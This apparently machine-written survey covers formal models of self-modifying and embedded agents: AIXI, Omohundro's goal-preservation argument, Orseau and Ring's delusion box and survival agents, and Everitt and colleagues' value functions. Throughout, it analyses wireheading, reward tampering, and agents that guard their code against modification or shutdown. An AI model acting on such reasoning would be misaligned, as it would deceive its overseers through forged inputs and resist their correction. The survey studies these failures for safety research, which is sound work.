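# Formal models of self-modifying and self-knowing agents

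## The standard model of an agent and what it leaves out

Formal models of self-modifying and self-knowing agents are mathematical descriptions of decision-makers that can change their own program, goals or inputs, and that hold beliefs about their own future actions. The models draw on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), decision theory and mathematical logic. The agents are idealised. Many have unlimited computing time, and some have powers that no computer could have, because theorists want to know what follows from pursuing a goal before they consider the limits of any particular machine. The main questions are whether such an agent would leave its own goals alone, and how far it could rely on the rewritten version of itself. Nearly all the models start from a standard picture of an agent in which neither question can arise.

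### The agent and its environment

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. At time step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, then step $t+1$ begins. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the definitions in a form that later work reuses. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a function from histories to actions, so it specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation, including those it never meets. A belief $\rho$ is a probability distribution over the next percept given the history and the agent's action, written $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Together, a policy and a belief assign a probability to every possible future, since the policy supplies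 the actions and the belief supplies the percepts.

The agent also needs something to aim at. A utility function $u$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent collects one such number per step. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the numbers that come later. The value of a history under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that point on:

$$V^{\pi}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u(h_{1:k})\right]$$

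Here $h_{1:k}$ is the history up to and including step $k$, and the expectation runs over futures weighted by $\rho$ and $\pi$. No step scores above 1, so the value can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value of a single action, usually written $Q$, is the same sum on the assumption that the agent takes that action now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[u(h_{1:t})+\gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:t})\right]$$

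An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats after any history.

Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept consists of an observation and a reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. In general, a utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions and the whole past, which will matter once the agent can interfere with the reward signal.

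Suppose a prospecting robot can dig or gather at each of two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing counted after the second step. Gathering always scores 0.3. A first dig scores 0.2 and turns up ore or rock with equal probability. A second dig scores 1 if the first one found ore and 0 if it found rock. After a first dig, the robot should therefore dig again if it found ore and gather if it found rock, so digging first has the value 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.785. The best plan that starts with gathering is to gather twice, which has the value 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. The robot should dig first, even though gathering scores more at that step.

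Suppose something had replaced the robot's second-step rule with "always gather". Digging first would then be worth only 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, and the robot should gather instead. The right action at step one therefore depends on which rule the robot will follow at step two. This never causes a problem in the standard model, because the agent always keeps the rule it started with.

### Markov decision processes and AIXI

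Histories grow without limit, and much of reinforcement learning avoids them by assuming that the environment has a state the agent can observe. In a Markov decision process, the probability of the next state, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the reward, $R(s,a)$, depend only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, and these rules stay the same over time. A policy then needs to depend only on the current state. The prospecting example can be modelled this way with a handful of states (start, ore found, rock found, and so on). The history-based model drops these assumptions, so it also covers environments in which the distant past still matters or the rules change.

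Many of the models of self-modification build on AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduced under the name AIξ. If an agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, choosing well is only a matter of maximising expected reward. Hutter's idea was to replace the unknown true probabilities with a universal belief, a weighted mixture of all computable environments in which shorter programs get more weight. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

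$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The innermost sum runs over every program $q$ that, when run on a universal computer $U$, would have produced the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the agent's actions. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses again, up to a last step $m$. No computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI is useful as a definition of perfect learning and planning with unlimited computation.

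### An agent outside its world

The formula for $V^\pi$ uses the same policy $\pi$ to choose every later action and the same utility function $u$ to score every later history, whatever the agent does in the meantime. An action affects the sum through the history and the percepts that follow, but it cannot change the policy or the utility function.

Hutter's original construction models the agent and environment as two separate Turing machines (abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes). Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. Each also has its own working tape, and Hutter describes these two tapes as "mutually inaccessible". Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. AIXI can change its actions in response to what it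 perceives, but nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the same assumption about reward. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent because, they argue, it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still be unable to change the computation.

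Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not part of the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world she must model. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but we do not yet have a comparably clear theory of embedded agents.

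### What breaks when the agent is part of the world

The first assumption that fails for an embedded agent is that its policy is fixed. The agent's program sits in physical memory, which its actions can reach. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The robot changes itself deliberately and the rover does so by accident, but in both cases a different policy acts from then on. The environment can also change the agent's policy. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that real agents depend on their surroundings for resources and are open to spying, manipulation and damage.

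Self-prediction is a subtler problem. In the standard model, the belief $\rho$ covers only percepts. The agent assigns no probabilities to its own future actions, because it chooses them. But an embedded agent's choices are part of the world, so a good enough model of the world would include them. This causes trouble when the agent compares actions in the usual way, by asking what would probably follow from each. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent is already certain it will not take an action, that action has probability zero, and the expected utility given the action is zero divided by zero.

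AIXI avoids the difficulty only because it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, and AIXI is not computable. This gap is harder to ignore when there are several agents. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent predicting others must account for their predictions of it. The paper therefore gives its agents beliefs about a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy, rather than about an environment that excludes it.

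The standard model also leaves out the source of the reward. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility function is to maximize the number in the register, a short routine that increments the register serves it better than playing chess. Omohundro compares this to wireheading, a term that refers to laboratory rats that gave up food to press a lever that stimulated their pleasure centres. His remedy is to define utility by what should happen in the world (games won) rather than by the instrument that records it. This helps with the register, but the agent still has to learn about the world through percepts, which also come through instruments.

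One could respond to all this by discarding the boundary between agent and environment altogether. But Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) point out in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that without a boundary it is unclear what would count as a self-modification, since there is no definite self to modify. Most of the formal work compromises by keeping the loop of actions and percepts but opening one specific channel across the boundary. Models of rewriting let an action also select the agent's next program or utility function. Causal influence diagrams (graphs of which variables affect which, with the agent's decisions and utilities marked) show whether a decision can affect the process that produces reward.

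### What counts as self-modification

Everitt and colleagues keep the loop but distinguish several things people can mean when they say an agent "changes itself." Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning.

The agent changes its policy if it replaces the rule that will pick its next moves. It changes its utility function if it uses a bug in the interface to swap "reward for winning" for "score 1 whatever happens". A new utility function normally brings a new policy with it, because the later agent will choose moves by the new standard. Both changes are self-modifications. The agent might instead tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. This changes the agent's percepts but not its policy or utility function. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word wireheading for this case and do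 not count it as self-modification. The distinction matters for safety because an agent proven never to change its utility function might still feed that function false information.

Ordinary learning is not self-modification either, because a policy in this framework is a function of the whole history. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms, estimate how good each action is in each state and revise those estimates after every step, so the learner may act quite differently in the same state in its thousandth game than in its first. Its policy already specified what to do after the longer history. Similarly, the rule "play the opening that has won most often so far" can produce different openings at different times while remaining the same rule. Self-modification begins only when an action replaces the policy with a different function.

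### Omohundro's argument

Much of the formal work is meant to test an informal argument that Omohundro (2008) made in *The Basic AI Drives*. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and one drive he describes is a system's tendency to protect its own goals.

Omohundro argues that a goal-seeking system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, including changes to its own software. These changes are unusually consequential because they affect everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it permanently, but even a slight change to its goals would make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. His example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. Few outcomes could be worse by the agent's original goals. The system will therefore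 examine itself closely before any rewrite, accept the changes that serve its current goals, and guard its utility function.

He also expects such systems to have a definite utility function and to protect it. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up its resources travelling in circles, and a system able to inspect its own design would want to remove such flaws. He does not think designers could simply forbid self-modification. A capable system would treat a barrier, or even a built-in aversion to rewriting itself, as an obstacle, and might build a proxy to do the forbidden computation. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar lesson, and look for agents that do not want to make harmful changes rather than agents that cannot make them.

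Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding the time that the stored function has the value zero. The function might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. Or an agent in a conflict might change its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and show its rivals the new function to deter them with a credible threat. He considers the first two unlikely in practice and finds the third more interesting.

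This informal argument is hard to fault, but it requires the agent to foresee how its altered self will act and to judge the result by its current goals. The prospecting robot shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that, along with its first dig, it can accept a rewrite that will make it spend the second step gathering whatever it has found, and will also give it a utility function that scores every history 1. Refusing is worth 0.785. A robot that foresees the change and scores it by its present utility function values acceptance at 0.47 and refuses. A robot that assumes it will keep following its old policy computes 0.785 for acceptance too, so it has no reason to prefer either option. A robot that scores the future by the utility function it will have then computes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and accepts, so Omohundro's conclusion holds only for the first robot.

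## Models in which the agent's code and inputs can be rewritten

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) presents a general model in which an agent can rewrite its own code with every action. The agent is closely based on AIXI, but at each step it outputs both an ordinary action and the program that will choose the next one. To stay the same, it outputs a copy of its current program. The environment can read the program the agent outputs but cannot change it.

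### How an agent becomes mortal

The standard value of an action takes for granted that the same policy will make every later choice. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper from the same year, instead let whichever program $c$ is then in place choose the next action:

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\left[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\right]$$

Here $h'$ is the history $h$ with the action $a$ and the observation $o$ added, and $w$ is the weight that the agent puts on utility at that step. When the environment has only read access, $c$ is the program that the agent sent. Nothing is lost if $c$ chooses as well as the old program would have, but if $c$ always outputs the same default action, the rest of the future is worth only what that action brings, even if other actions would bring more. Ring and Orseau call an agent in this position mortal because it can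 end up with code that no longer optimises its utility function, even though it may keep receiving percepts as before.

Orseau and Ring also introduced an offer they named the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* defines it, the agent gets a larger reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into a program that only ever takes a default action. Read access to the agent's code makes the offer enforceable, because the environment can check that the agent has made the change.

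Suppose an agent counts the next ten steps equally and can earn 0.6 at each of them with its present program, for a total of 6. If the simpleton would receive 1 at every step, accepting the offer to become it is worth 10. A utility maximiser accepts, because the formula gives intelligence no value of its own. If the agent assigns probability 0.7 to the offer being genuine, and the simpleton would otherwise earn nothing, accepting is worth 7 and the agent still accepts. If the offer is false, the agent then earns nothing and cannot go back, because the simpleton only ever sends its own program.

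### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's companion paper starts with an agent that cannot change its code but can change what it observes. Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which runs a program chosen by the agent on each observation before the agent receives it. If $o^e_t$ is the inner environment's output and $d_t$ is the agent's program, the agent observes $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. It represents any way a capable agent might interfere with its own sensors or with the hardware that issues its reward. The agent does not know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the possibility as high a probability as their argument needs.

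A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be that probability and let $\bar r$ be the expected reward per step for an agent that has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)\times 1$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $\bar r$ if there is a box and, on the most generous assumption, the full reward of 1 if there is none. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

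$$P(DB)>P(DB)\,\bar r+\big(1-P(DB)\big),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3. At a probability of 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest play at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step might not switch until it is about 91% sure that the box exists. These thresholds are the latest points at which the agent would switch. If honest play also earned only 0.5 in a world without a box, and trying to program a missing box earned nothing, the agent would switch as soon as $P(DB)$ passed 0.5.

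A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The score starts at 1 and halves with every step of delay. The agent can forge those observations with a delusion box (DB), to which it assigns probability $P(DB)$. If the shortest convincing sequence takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the expected score is at least $P(DB)\times2^{-3}$ from using the box and at most $2^{-10}$ from reaching the goal, so the agent will use the box if $P(DB)$ is just above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Omohundro's remedy for the chess-playing robot was to define utility by games won rather than by a counter. This helps little if the utility function can detect a win only through observations, as with the goal-seeking agent.

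The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it predicts its next input correctly. Each wrong prediction discards at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight $w$. If the environments with a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-5}$ and the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent makes about 5 errors before it concludes that it has a box and about 100 before it identifies the true environment. It can therefore program the box to output a predictable sequence, and stop making errors, long before it identifies the true environment.

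Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant future step. The output of a box the agent has programmed itself cannot help it distinguish between environments that contain the box, so it has to observe the inner environment to learn more. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

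A deluded reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it keeps its information about the world. Deluded goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) later extended this kind of analysis in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They start from AIXI, introduce a spectrum of partially embedded agents and look for ways these agents could wirehead.

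### When the environment can also write the code

An agent whose code is fixed risks nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau therefore move the code into the inner environment, which can now overwrite it as well as read it, while an oracle (an infinitely fast external computer) runs it. At each step the agent sends a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposed next version of itself. The environment returns an observation and the version that will actually run.

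For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent has some reason to explore, since knowledge of the world helps it avoid danger, but it may stop exploring too early. Suppose it suspects that a certain action will make the environment delete its code for one step and then restore it. Once this suspicion is strong enough, the agent never tries the action again, so it will never find out if the environment changes and the action becomes harmless.

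Ring and Orseau then argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. They argue this for a special case in which only two programs can ever run, and the agent can still receive everything the inner environment sends out, including the true reward, alongside the forged one. The original program sets the box to report a reward of 1, and the other program, a simpleton, makes it report 0. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of steps its original program runs, which is also what the survival agent maximises. Tasks in the inner environment affect the agent's score only if they affect whether something will overwrite its code.

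The argument depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. If some other program would also set the box to 1 and guard itself equally well, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by turning into it, whereas the survival agent would resist because it values its exact code. Ring and Orseau present such results as "statements" and "arguments" where they cannot offer theorems and proofs, and they suggest, but do not prove, that the special case has a more general meaning.

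The other agents follow this pattern less closely. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then retreat into the box. It might also achieve its goal in the real world if the task is not too dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must watch the world to stay safe, but doing so leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it must be intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal.

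Ring and Orseau show only that a knowledge-seeking agent would do what its utility function describes, though they conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The utility function gives no weight to tasks that people might want done, and the agent would still try to stop others from modifying it.

### Choosing the next policy by name

Everitt and colleagues give a cleaner definition of the same idea. In their model of policy modification, each action is a pair $a_t=(\check a_t,p_{t+1})$. The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and $p_{t+1}$ names the policy that will act at the next step. A function $\iota$ maps names to policies, so $\pi_{t+1}=\iota(p_{t+1})$. A policy that always selects itself is non-modifying, and if there is only one name, the model reduces to the standard agent. Unlike in Ring and Orseau's writable model, the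 policy the agent selects is always the one that acts next.

It might seem simpler to put the next policy itself into the action, without a name, but this is impossible. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and a history records past actions. If every policy could appear inside an action, there would be at least as many histories as policies. Yet the functions from a set of histories to two or more actions always outnumber the histories. Ten histories and two actions already allow 1,024 different policies, and the same excess holds for infinite sets. Writing $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies, we would have

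$$|\Pi|\ge 2^{|\Pi|}>|\Pi|$$

which is a contradiction. Some policies must therefore lack names.

A natural set of names is the set of all computer programs, with a program interpreter as $\iota$. The agent can then select any computable policy. To stay unchanged, it must select its current policy again, so that policy also needs a name. AIXI's policy is not computable, so AIXI could not choose to remain AIXI if ordinary programs were the only names. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem with their oracle, which can run code that no real computer could.

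In the model of utility modification, each action consists of a world action and the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. By choosing a utility function, an agent can make nearly any change in behaviour that it could make by choosing a policy, because in the standard setting every policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen and 0 otherwise. The remaining difference is that a new utility function may also change how the agent scores the future.

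Both models exaggerate what an agent can do by letting it make any available rewrite at any step. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if an agent that can always rewrite itself would decline to, an agent with fewer opportunities is less worrying.

### Environments that respond to the rewrite

A history in these models contains world actions, rewrites and percepts. Everitt and colleagues call a function modification-independent if its value never changes when the rewrites are deleted from the history. They assume that both the utility function and the belief have this property. If two robots dig at the same place and only one also changes its program, both must expect the same distribution of percepts from the dig and give the same score to the same results. The rewrite can still matter a great deal, but only through the world actions the new program chooses.

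The assumption about utility means that the designers have not given the agent a utility function that penalises rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially the same, and it would be hard to write a utility function that penalised only the others. They describe the assumption about belief as mainly technical, and reasonable as long as the agent's internals have some integrity.

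In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) describe a simple environment that breaks this assumption. It can read the agent's program, and it gives a reward of 0 to one particular program and 1 to all others. Suppose the prospecting robot runs that program. If the robot digs and keeps its program, it gets 0. If it digs and switches to any other program, even one that would make all the same choices afterwards, it gets 1 from then on. The world actions are identical in the two cases, but the percepts differ. Orseau and Ring use the example to show that, once an environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments, because an environment that penalises the agent in this way can be built for any agent.

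The Simpleton Gambit also violates modification-independence, because the reward depends on the rewrite itself. Two of the exceptions that Omohundro allowed to his argument for goal preservation violate it too. In one, an agent adopts vengeful goals and shows them to its rivals. It expects the rivals to react to the new goals before it has acted on them, so its belief depends on the rewrite. In the other, the agent's utility function refers to its own stored copy, so the function depends on the rewrite directly. The assumption therefore excludes every situation in which someone else can inspect the agent's code and respond to it, including many in which an agent would have a good reason to change.

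### Agents that the environment computes

In all of these models, something outside the world still runs the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes this last separation between agent and world in stages. Orseau and Ring begin with a self-modifying agent that has limited computing steps and memory. Its policy receives only the latest observation, so the agent can remember something only by writing it into its next program. Taking notes therefore counts as self-modification in this model, but not in that of Everitt and colleagues, where the policy receives the whole history.

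In the next stage, space embedding, the agent's code and memory sit inside the environment. The agent can only propose its next program. The environment determines the actual next program and can write anything into the agent's storage, so a separate observation channel is no longer necessary. Such an agent can predict, for example, that its engineers will update its code to work with a new sensor. AIXI cannot make that prediction even in principle, and neither can the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

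An environment that can alter an agent's memory causes problems even if it cannot alter the agent's code. Orseau and Ring examined this case in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) and found environments in which an agent can be optimal only if it behaves truly at random.

In the final stage, space-time embedding, the environment also does the agent's computing. If $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent at step $t$, the value of a sequence of states is

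$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. There are no actions in this formula and nothing to maximise. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit within a given length, and the optimal agent is the initial program with the highest value. After that the laws of the environment determine everything. Orseau and Ring remark that genuine choice belongs only to whatever process writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, and that the programmers are part of the environment too.

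Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact. Gliders, which are small moving patterns, come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and with enough cells it might have to detect gliders and dodge them. The heart may drift away from the original square, and the agent need not represent the utility function by which Orseau and Ring judge it.

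This model is the most realistic of the group but the least informative about what an agent would do. It defines which initial program would be best, given a utility function and an accurate enough belief about the universe, but it does not predict whether that program would protect its goals or forge its inputs. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the universe to solve the equation. They score each program from outside, which avoids the problem of an agent that reasons about itself, and leave the best program to handle self-reference as well as it can. Anyone who tries to write such a program faces the problem again. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Fallenstein and Soares on an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one logical model, a naive design reasons its way into putting off an important task for ever.

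Once the environment runs the agent, it is also unclear which part of the world counts as the agent. Orseau and Ring raise this question but do not answer it. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) addresses it with operator algebra, representing a system's updates, its ability to tell states apart and its self-description as three operators. He shows that if updating interferes with the ability to tell states apart, it also interferes with any self-description built from that ability, unless the relevant terms cancel. The result is correct but elementary, since it follows from the product rule for commutators. Perrier also derives a condition on features that stay fixed under both updating and telling states apart. He presents it as an extra condition, but every such feature meets it automatically. The formalism provides terms for asking whether a rewritten system is still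 the same system, but the theorem does not bear on which rewrites an agent would choose.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau's mortal agent loses its competence and goes on receiving percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent whose percepts stop. They found a model of this already present in AIXI's mathematics. AIXI's belief is a mixture of programs, and some programs produce output for a while and then run for ever without producing any more. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

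$$L(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A policy gives an action only for a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

A model in which the agent's percepts can stop is provably equivalent to a more familiar one, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of 0 at every later step. The 0 follows from the value formula and was not chosen deliberately. The formula sums over percepts, so futures without percepts add nothing to the sum.

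Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but it can reverse them when death has an implicit value of 0. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either earn 0.6 per step forever, which is worth 6, or step off a cliff and die, which is worth 0. It avoids the cliff. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.4 per step, or −4 in total, while death is still worth 0, so the agent steps off. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative, it avoids certain death whenever some alternative has positive value. If they are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Designers can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state to the model and choosing its reward.

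Another problem for an agent that has to learn its environment is that it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI is in an environment that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step, and that it also considers a safe environment, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Surviving a step has probability 0.9 in the true environment and 1 in the safe one, so each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds on the true environment by 0.9. If the odds start even, they are about 0.12 to 1 after 20 steps and 0.005 to 1 after 50. AIXI therefore becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, and it cannot learn from its death, the only event that would be evidence of the danger.

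Martin and colleagues also prove that, on the path AIXI actually follows, its estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the limit. This result matters little for a constant risk like this one, because the probability of surviving forever is zero. The step-by-step loss of caution is more worrying because it affects an agent that has survived for only a while.

AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. If staying on the path is perfectly safe and stepping off the cliff is certainly fatal, an agent that always stays on the path collects no evidence about the cliff, so it keeps its initial suspicion that the edge is dangerous. It loses that suspicion only by taking risks and surviving them.

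Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reward range might serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself much further, and its designers would not have to specify or enforce a tripwire. They also point out that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for the agent to destroy itself. Their learning result adds another difficulty, because each attempt the agent survives would make it more confident that it cannot die.

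## How an agent values a future in which it has been changed

An agent that can rewrite itself has to assign values to futures in which a different program makes its decisions. The standard value formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the policy and utility function never change. If a rewrite can replace either one, the definition of the value function has to specify whether the agent scores later steps by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It also has to specify whether the agent predicts that its current policy or the rewritten one will choose its later actions.

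### Three value functions

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ in how they value a future in which they may have been changed. A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function and assumes it will keep its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy it will have at that point.

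In the formulas below, $t$ is the time when the agent deliberates and $k$ is a step in the future it imagines. The expectation is over the next percept.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that acts in the future | Value of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present (the main result also holds for future) | $Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h_{1:t})+\gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h_{1:t})\right]$ |
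| Ignorant | Present | Present | $Q_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h_{<k}a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_{1:k})+\gamma V_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h_{1:k})\right]$ |
| Realistic | Present | Future | $Q_t^{\mathrm{re}}(h_{<k}a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_{1:k})+\gamma V_t^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k})\right]$ |

In each row, $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ takes after the history $h$, so the formula is recursive, with each value depending on the value one step later. The hedonistic formula uses $u_{t+1}$ where the others use the fixed function $u_t$. The realistic formula uses $\pi_{k+1}$ where the others use $\pi$, and its $Q$ needs no separate policy because the action $a_k$ already selects the next policy.

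If the agent cannot rewrite itself, then $u_{t+1}=u_t$ and $\pi_{k+1}=\pi$, and all three formulas reduce to the standard one. The agents therefore behave identically until a rewrite becomes available. If the agent can change its policy but not its utility function, the hedonistic formula gives the same values as the ignorant one.

Agents built on the assumption that their actions cannot change their own workings are typically ignorant. But an agent could also model its own rewrites accurately and still choose by the ignorant formula, so an ignorant agent does not necessarily lack information. Work on reward tampering draws much the same contrast between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

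### One rewrite, three values

The formulas can give very different values for the chess agent that plays through a text interface. It has found the bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and normal play earns 0.6 per step. If it replaces the function, its current move stays the same, but its later play earns only 0.2 per step by the original utility function, because the new one gives it no reason to look for good moves.

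Without the rewrite, the agents have nothing to disagree about. Each values normal play at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because it uses $u_{t+1}$ to score even the step at which it makes the change. Scoring that step with its present utility function would give 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function and expects its present policy to continue, so it values the rewrite at 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. The realistic agent foresees that it will play worse and values the rewrite at 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.1) = 2.4. The hedonistic agent therefore makes the rewrite, the realistic agent declines it, and the ignorant agent has no preference.

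Everitt and colleagues measure the performance of all three agents by the expected sum of the original utility function $u_1$ over what will actually happen. The rewrite scores 2.4 whichever agent makes it.

### Hedonistic and ignorant agents

Let $u'$ be the utility function that gives 1 to every history. Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues shows that a policy that always selects $u'$ is optimal for the hedonistic value function, whatever world actions it takes, because no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ and such a policy reaches that limit. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts its future policy.

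The theorem shows that rewriting is optimal, but not that it is the only optimal course. A hedonistic agent certain to score 1 at every step without rewriting would gain nothing from it. Any other hedonistic agent that could select $u'$ would prefer to do so.

What the agent does after the rewrite is less clear. Every move now scores the same, so it may play arbitrarily badly. If being switched off ends its stream of 1s, it could lose up to 10 units of value, so it may become something like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Everitt and colleagues treat this as the worst case. In a milder case they also consider possible, the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to each case.

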